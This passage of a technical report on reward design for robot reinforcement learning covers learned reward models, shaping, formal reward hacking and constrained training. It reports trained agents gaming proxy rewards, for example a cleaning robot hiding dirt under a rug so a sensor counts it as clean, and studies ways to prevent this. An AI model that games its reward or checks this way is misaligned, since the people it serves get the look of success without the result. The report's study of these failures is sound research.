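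Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) include mistakes in the training data for *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, a successor to the model that Tan and colleagues used for inserting parts. They edit frames from successful videos to show a wrong object, an empty grasp or a failure to let go, and label each edited frame with the negative of its original progress. For example, a frame from 60% of the way through a success gets 0.6, and its edited version gets −0.6. The model also receives earlier frames from the same attempt, which helps when different stages look alike.

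Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without each addition. In three simulated tasks, average success was 72.2% with neither, 75.1% with history alone, 80.6% with failures alone and 86.8% with both. On a physical robot that had to insert the same block four times in a row, history helped much more than failures did. The robot completed 46 of 80 insertions with neither addition, 50 with failures alone, 67 with history alone and 71 with both. The scene looks much the same after each insertion, so a model without history can't easily distinguish the second from the third.

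A reward model can also withhold reward when its estimate is uncertain. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the robot's last few frames with short clips from one successful demonstration and uses the position of the best match as the robot's progress. The robot earns a reward only if the match is close enough and the progress is higher than at any earlier point in the attempt. In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed one earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without the requirement for a close match, it earned 1.89 times as much.

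On a physical robot, RARM was compared with both Robometer and a reward for success alone.

After 90 practice attempts, the robot folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 tests with RARM, 9 with Robometer and 7 with the success reward. When it handed an object from one arm to the other, the results were 23, 5 and 14, so it did worse with Robometer's detailed feedback than without it. These figures compare whole models, but Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested the confidence requirement separately in two simulated tasks, where policies did worse without it. The requirement helps only when the model is unsure about a failure, and it may not be unsure when a robot pulls the neighbouring drawer, because that motion can still closely match the demonstration.

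In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide a task into stages such as approaching, grasping and moving. The reward at each step depends on the current stage and the progress within it, and success earns a reward of 1. For tasks that need a grasp, a separate small network must detect a stable grip before the robot gets credit for the next stage. Without this check, the reward switched to the next stage too early in two simulated tasks, and the robot often continued with an empty gripper or dropped the object. For the physical robot, they only used the reward model to score recorded videos.

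This design could also bring back the doorway problem, because a robot that has almost finished might earn 0.95 at every step. Finishing is better only if the robot keeps earning 1 per step afterwards.

The table lists the measured effect of each defence on its own.

| Defence | Measured effect | Did the researchers train policies with and without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures (Fang and colleagues) | Average error in progress fell from 0.131 to 0.081 | No |
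| Edited failures (Xu and colleagues) | Success rose from 72.2% to 80.6%, insertions from 46 to 50 of 80 | Yes, in simulation and on a robot |
| History (Xu and colleagues) | Success rose from 72.2% to 75.1%, insertions from 46 to 67 of 80 | Yes, in simulation and on a robot |
| Confidence requirement (Yang, Wang and colleagues) | Higher success in two tasks | Yes, in simulation |
| Grasp check (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | Fewer moves with an empty gripper in two tasks | Yes, in simulation |
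| Putting objects back (Luo and colleagues) | Rise in wrong-drawer failures shrank from 10.9 to 1.9 points | Yes, in simulation, with the final policies also tested on a robot |

Most of these results are success rates. In the drawer task, the success rate rose along with wrong-drawer failures, so these results don't show whether the other defences would have prevented those failures.

If people or a simulator can label some attempts, a simpler option is to train a small network to recognise success in one task. Luo and colleagues did this for the drawer task with 384 labelled attempts, some from policies trained against a learned reward. Starting from their second policy, Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying its score by the small network's estimate raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The small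 network did just as well without Robometer, raising success by 15.8 points.

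## Using the shaped reward for training and the task for judgement

Designers choose shaping terms to help an untrained robot learn, but a reward that works well for training may still rank trained policies in the wrong order. In the docking example at the start of the report, run A stopped one move short of the dock and still earned more shaped reward than run B, which reached it. People should therefore use the task measure to choose among trained policies and to decide whether the chosen one is good enough.

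The choice of measure matters because a training run usually saves copies of the network at intervals, and someone has to pick one. In *OVRL-V2*, the flawed training reward would have favoured a copy that kept re-entering the goal area, but the researchers chose by success rate.

### Good training rewards that misstate the goal

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the agent's reward from the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness. They then searched for the reward that produced the fittest learners. One experiment used the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues later gave to human designers. A thirsty agent can't eat in this grid, and fitness was the number of steps, out of 75,000, that the agent spent without hunger.

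Out of 3,240 rewards, this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The most literal reward, 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. This probably helped because drinking immediately raises a hungry agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01, whereas the benefit of eating comes only after a walk to the food. A thirst penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so valuable that the agent didn't eat often enough.

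The table makes little sense as a description of what the designer wants. When the agent has just eaten, the table gives it twice as much reward if it is thirsty as it does if it isn't. The agent is rarely in either state, so these two numbers probably matter less. The table was still the best of the rewards searched at getting the agent to eat.

In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward reduced the penalty for hunger while a box was half open. As a result, the agent practised opening boxes during the first 10,000 steps, when nothing it did could raise its fitness, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

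Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced this kind of benefit to the learner's limits. In one of their tasks, an agent searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only from the same square, and it could not remember where it had looked. The table shows how much it ate with different rewards.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
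| Moving at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded mainly for actions it had not tried recently | 74.5 |
| No memory limit, for comparison | 115.3 |

The third agent's reward weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989, although the designer cared only about worms. In another version, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. Changing the reward helped there too, but once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward did better than the plain one for eating.

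The best training reward therefore depends on the agent's memory, planning and learning algorithm, while the designer's goal stays the same. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, separates the two by defining one reward function to evaluate the agent's behaviour and another, chosen by the designer, to guide it. These experiments used small grids and simple agents. Eureka, which has GPT-4 write rewards, applies the same division to simulated robots by ranking candidate rewards with a separate fitness function.

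### How often a simpler reward changes the order

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a formal definition of a reward that can misorder policies. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions. The two are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

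The cleaning robot described earlier shows how easily this happens. Suppose each of the three rooms is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one outcome above another that the owner prefers. If it counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values those two rooms at 2 in total.

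Even the safe cases depend on the robot following a fixed plan. If it acts partly at random, as most policies do during training, its reward can favour the worse policy. In one of the safe cases, cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the robot earns 1 for each room it cleans. If the robot always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, it earns 1.1 on average and the owner gets 1.15. If it always cleans just the kitchen, it earns 1 and the owner gets 2.

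The paper proves that if the set of policies includes every randomised policy, two rewards are hackable unless they put all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are close to the best under the simpler reward doesn't avoid the problem. The paper concludes that learned rewards are perhaps best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning". The proof doesn't depend on where a reward comes from, so it also applies to hand-written shaping.

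The paper also says that its conservative definitions weaken this conclusion. One reversed pair is enough to make a reward hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never produce either policy. The docking reward is hackable because of runs A and B, yet the direct run C is best under both the reward and the task measure. The theorem is a good reason to check a reward's ranking before trusting it, but it doesn't predict that training will go wrong.

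### Scoring a shortcut before training

A designer can do part of this checking before any training. Earlier sections described scoring a hand-driven run to find out why a robot had failed. Comparing that score with the score for a suspected shortcut, such as waiting in the doorway, can expose a bad reward.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) made this comparison with a simulated robot on a 5-by-5 grid containing four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry patches to the bin one at a time or cover a patch with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that look clean, including those covered by a rug, while the task measure counts the patches delivered to the bin. Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them for 40 steps on each of 20 random layouts.

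| Policy | Squares that looked clean at the end | Patches delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Deliver the dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The sensor scores are nearly equal, which is already a warning sign. Under this reward, the robot has no incentive to deliver the dirt, and it can cover a patch with a single action.

Discounting makes the comparison worse by favouring robots that earn rewards sooner. The trained agent's reward was the change in the number of clean-looking squares, with γ = 0.95, so picking up a patch and covering it each earned 1 immediately. Suppose one robot covers a patch of dirt every 4 steps, while another needs 12 steps per patch because it takes the dirt to the bin. Over four patches, the discounted return is 2.59 for covering and 1.71 for delivering. The check should therefore use the same discount factor and time limit as the training program.

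Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward for 500 episodes, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. In its final run, the agent covered two patches and delivered none.

This check only covers shortcuts that someone thinks of. Before *OVRL-V2*, nobody seems to have thought of a robot leaving the goal area to turn round. Luo and colleagues' check for learned rewards uses attempts from the starting policy instead of scripted ones, so it can catch common failures that nobody would have scripted. Plotting success next to reward during training also helps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites earlier studies in which the true reward rose with the training reward at first, then suddenly collapsed while the training reward kept rising.

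### Limits in place of penalties

Once a designer knows about a shortcut, they can limit it with a constraint, which applies however much reward the robot could gain from the shortcut. A penalty only reduces that reward, so the robot will still take the shortcut if it earns more than the penalty subtracts.

Osei's grid makes it possible to calculate what a limit would guarantee. Each patch that the robot deals with ends up in the bin, under a rug, or still in the robot's hold when time runs out. All three add 1 to the sensor reward, but only the first is a delivery. If the *cost* is the number of patches in the other two groups, then

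$$\text{sensor reward} = \text{patches delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

If the training program keeps the cost at or below *K*, the number of deliveries is at least the sensor reward minus *K* in every episode. With *K* = 0, the sensor reward and the task measure are equal.

Osei derived this guarantee but did not train an agent with a hard limit. Instead, the trained agent lost 2 for each unit of cost, more than the 1 it could gain by covering a patch. It also learned from 20 demonstration episodes, which supplied half of each training batch. In its final run, it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Its sensor reward was 3 and its cost was 1, so it must have finished with a patch still in its hold, although the paper describes the final policy as free of such cases.

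The penalty alone probably was not enough. In an earlier version, as new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the program's memory, the agent's task performance fell back towards that of the agent without a penalty. The result also comes from a single layout. The guarantee would be harder to get in a real home, because the penalty has to cover every way of making a room look clean without cleaning it. If the robot could also push dirt under the sofa, the equation would no longer hold.

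### Requiring improvement on the task

Osei's agent never received the task measure as a reward. If the training program can calculate it, the program can use it to keep the shaped reward in check. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, do this with a method called HEPO, which trains two policies together. One, π_H, learns only from the shaped reward, which they call the heuristic. The other, π, learns from both rewards and has to do at least as well on the task as the first:

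$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H).$$

Here *J* is the return from the task reward and *H* is the return from the heuristic. The program gives the task reward a weight of 1 + α. α rises when π does worse on the task than π_H, so that the task counts for more, and falls when π does better. Each policy makes half of the practice attempts and both learn from all of them, so the method needs no more practice than ordinary training.

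Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, with five runs per method on each. A policy trained with HEPO had a 62% chance of beating one trained on the heuristic alone. The advantage is modest, but the heuristics were carefully engineered rewards that came with the benchmarks. Policies trained only on the task reward generally did worse than those trained on the heuristic. Adding the two rewards gave slightly worse results than the heuristic alone.

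This last result must come from imperfect learning. If training always found the best policy, the policy with the highest *J* + *H* would already meet the constraint. Its total would be at least as high as π_H's, and no policy has a higher *H* than π_H, so its *J* could not be lower. The constraint therefore makes a difference only when training fails to find the best policy, by giving the task more weight when π has a lower *J* than π_H.

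HEPO therefore also can't repair a heuristic that makes failure the best option. In the cup example, a policy trained on the uncapped force reward crushes the cup and has a task return of 0. Every policy has a task return of at least 0, so the constraint excludes none of them. Crushing the cup still has the highest combined return, at 200 compared with 35 for a gentle lift.

HEPO helped more with rewards written by non-experts. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for a simulated arm that had to open a cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the result with the benchmark's own heuristic, the middle half of the runs averaged 0.94 with HEPO and 0.44 with ordinary training on the heuristic. HEPO did clearly better with nine of the twelve rewards. Two rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. Comparing the rewards for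 a hand-driven run and a retreat from the cabinet would have shown the mistake before training.

Potential-based shaping guarantees policy invariance, but Lee and colleagues also object to this property as a goal for reward design. They would prefer a method that improves on the policy they already have. Their objection is reasonable, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's failed training runs support it.

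Lee and colleagues' own evidence on this point is weaker. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone in their tests, and they take this to show that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. But they used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. A potential may depend only on the state, and the cabinet heuristic, for example, also penalizes actions. Even with a valid potential, slow learning would not contradict the theorem.

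### Learning how much of the shaping to use

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), have the training program learn the mixture of rewards. An inner loop trains a policy on

$$r = \varphi_1(s,a) + \varphi_2(s)\, r_{\text{task}} + \varphi_3(s)\, r_{\text{extra}},$$

where *r*₍extra₎ is the designer's shaping reward. An outer loop changes the φ terms to improve the policy's score on the task reward alone. It also favours mixtures that work with a low discount factor, because their rewards show quickly whether an action was good. If the extra reward is harmful, the program can reduce its weight to zero or make it negative. For example, one grid gave 100 at the goal and a misleading 50 for entering the centre square, which can teach an agent to circle around the centre. The program learned to penalise entering that square.

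The table shows results for two standard problems, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Pole, helpful extra reward | Pole, misleading extra reward | Car, helpful extra reward | Car, partly helpful extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based formula | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

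The learned mixture did well in all four cases, while the simple sum did well only when the extra reward was good. On the pole task, the formula in the third row failed with the helpful reward and got a perfect score with the misleading one. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the extra reward depending on the agent's action, which the theorem doesn't allow.

The results are reversed because, when the shaping terms are summed from any step onwards, the later terms cancel and leave minus the extra reward for the current action. An extra reward for an action, whether good or bad, therefore becomes a penalty for it.

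### Fading the shaping out

Shaping is most useful early in training, so a designer can also reduce it over time. In *Policy Transfer via Modularity*, Clavera, Held and Abbeel trained a robot arm in simulation to push a block to a target. The basic reward was the negative of the block's distance from the target. An untrained arm rarely touches the block, so it learned very little from this reward. The researchers added terms for bringing the hand close to the block and for lining up the hand, block and target.

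The form of these terms changed gradually during training, so that by the end only ordinary potential-based shaping remained. The final reward therefore had the same best policy as the basic reward. This schedule, called reward guiding, reached the same accuracy as ordinary potential-based shaping with 40% as many training iterations. On a physical PR2 robot, the trained policy pushed the block to within 2 cm of the target in 70% of 20 trials. The failures came from errors in locating the block, sometimes because the arm hid it from the camera.

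Fading changes which policy is best at the end, but it doesn't erase what the robot has learned. A robot that has learned to wait in the doorway may not try the last few metres after the reward for waiting disappears, so it never discovers the docking bonus. The two-stage curriculum described earlier starts with the task terms and adds the others later, which avoids this risk but doesn't help when the task reward is sparse.

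### Cancelling the shaping in successful runs

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) keeps the shaping throughout training but cancels it whenever the agent succeeds. Its agents follow instructions in a grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a green key. One network detects when the agent has completed a simple step, such as going to the red ball, and another learns which steps help with which instructions. The agent earns a small bonus the first time it completes each relevant step in an episode. At the end, the program subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, if the agent has completed the whole instruction, and otherwise lets the agent keep them.

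Take a robot that earns 0.5 at each of two checkpoints, at steps 10 and 20, and 10 for docking at step 30. With γ = 0.99, the program subtracts

$$0.5 \times 0.99^{-20} + 0.5 \times 0.99^{-10} \approx 1.16$$

from the docking reward, leaving 8.84. The discounted return is then exactly what it would have been without checkpoints, so successful runs compete only on the task. Failed runs still differ in how many checkpoints the robot reached, and these differences are what an untrained robot can learn from. Grześ's rule for potentials, by contrast, cancels the shaping in failed episodes too.

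The bonuses have to be small enough for a slow success to beat any failure. Mirchandani and colleagues require

$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^{H} r_H}{n},$$

where λ is the bonus, *H* the time limit, *r_H* the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and *n* the number of possible bonuses. With a limit of 100 steps, a docking reward of 10 and five checkpoints, λ has to be below 0.73.

The method sped up learning in four of six environments. It made no difference in one where the simple steps were almost as hard as the whole task, and it helped only slightly in one with more than 1.5 million possible instructions. Mirchandani and colleagues ran each method three times per environment. The network that recognises completed steps needed 15,000 positive and negative examples for each kind of step, which would be expensive to collect with a physical robot.

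### The success test is also a proxy

One objection to relying on the task measure is that it is also only a proxy for what people want. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) counted a simulated push as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of its target. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) used the same task with a threshold of 5 cm. A robot that always leaves the object 6 cm from its target would succeed every time under the 7 cm threshold but never under the 5 cm one.

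Training puts much more pressure on the shaped reward than selection puts on the success test. A learning algorithm may adjust a network over millions of steps to raise the reward, while people choose from perhaps twenty saved policies. People can also measure a few hundred test runs more carefully than millions of training steps, for example by adding a second camera or having someone look under the rug. The test has less of an advantage over the shaped reward if training also uses it as a reward, as HEPO does. The final test should then include a measurement that played no part in training.

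Choosing the policy with the best test score also slightly overstates how good it is. Suppose twenty saved policies all succeed 80% of the time, and each gets 50 test runs. The best of the twenty will score about 90% by luck. Estimating the chosen policy's true success rate requires testing it again on new runs.

### When the sparse reward teaches better

People can use any amount of shaping during training, provided they judge the result by the task. This addresses another objection, that the distinction between teaching and judging has little practical value because a robot may learn nothing from the task reward. Jain and colleagues' camera-guided agents, for example, had 0.2% success when trained with a sparse reward.

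A shaped reward also does not always train a robot better than a sparse one. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm with a sparse reward failed at all three tasks. They then added *hindsight replay*, in which the program stores each attempt a second time as if the object's final position had been the goal. A failed push becomes a successful push to a different place, and the robot can learn from it. With this change, the robot solved all three tasks almost perfectly using the sparse reward.

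When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on the object's distance from the target, the robot could not solve any of the tasks, with or without hindsight replay. The best of these rewards was minus the squared distance at each step. They suggest that the shaped rewards failed because they differ greatly from the test for success and because they penalize clumsy early attempts, and they saw some agents learn not to touch the box at all.

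A small calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target, and an inexperienced robot's push leaves it 5 cm away half the time and 30 cm away the other half. The average squared distance after a push is (0.0025 + 0.09)/2, or about 0.046 square metres, compared with 0.04 if the robot leaves the box alone. The shaped reward is therefore higher on average for doing nothing, even though pushing succeeds half the time with a 7 cm threshold.

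This comparison has limits. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried only simple forms of shaping, and they note that successful rewards for difficult manipulation tasks are usually more complicated. In the lifting task, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* left out this head start, and hindsight replay alone then always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the head start was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. Hindsight replay also requires outcomes that could have been useful goals, which is true of a box pushed to the wrong place but not of a crushed cup.

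### Preferences that a success test leaves out

The most serious objection is that a shaped reward may include things people want. A test that checks only whether the cup left the table misses how gently the robot held it, which a well-designed force reward takes into account.

Some of the methods above could make this worse. Gupta and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for torque at its joints. When they quadrupled the torque penalty, ordinary training made no progress, but the robot still learned to run with their method. The method evaluates a policy only by forward movement, so it can ignore the torque penalty whenever that helps. This is an advantage if the penalty was only there to aid learning, but it discards something important if the owner has to pay for worn-out motors.

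Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid whose reward for walking like a human might stop it from finding a faster gait. They count this as a drawback of the heuristic, but someone who shares a corridor with the robot might prefer the human gait.

These cases show that a task measure can be incomplete, but they don't justify judging a robot by its total shaped reward, because a high score on one term can hide a failure on another. It is better to ask, for each term, whether anyone would reject a robot that did the job but scored badly on that term. People would reject a robot that grips the cup too hard, but not one whose hand took an indirect route to it. The task measure should therefore include a limit on force, even if the training reward also keeps a force term. The distance between hand and cup matters only for training.

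When a task measure has several parts, the designer can set a separate requirement for each instead of weighting them. For example, the robot might have to lift the cup in at least 95% of 200 test runs, never press with more than 12 N and never break a cup. But passing such a test doesn't rule out rare failures. If no cup breaks in 200 runs, the true breakage rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If a 1% breakage rate would be unacceptable, the designer needs more test runs or a force limit built into the gripper's controller.
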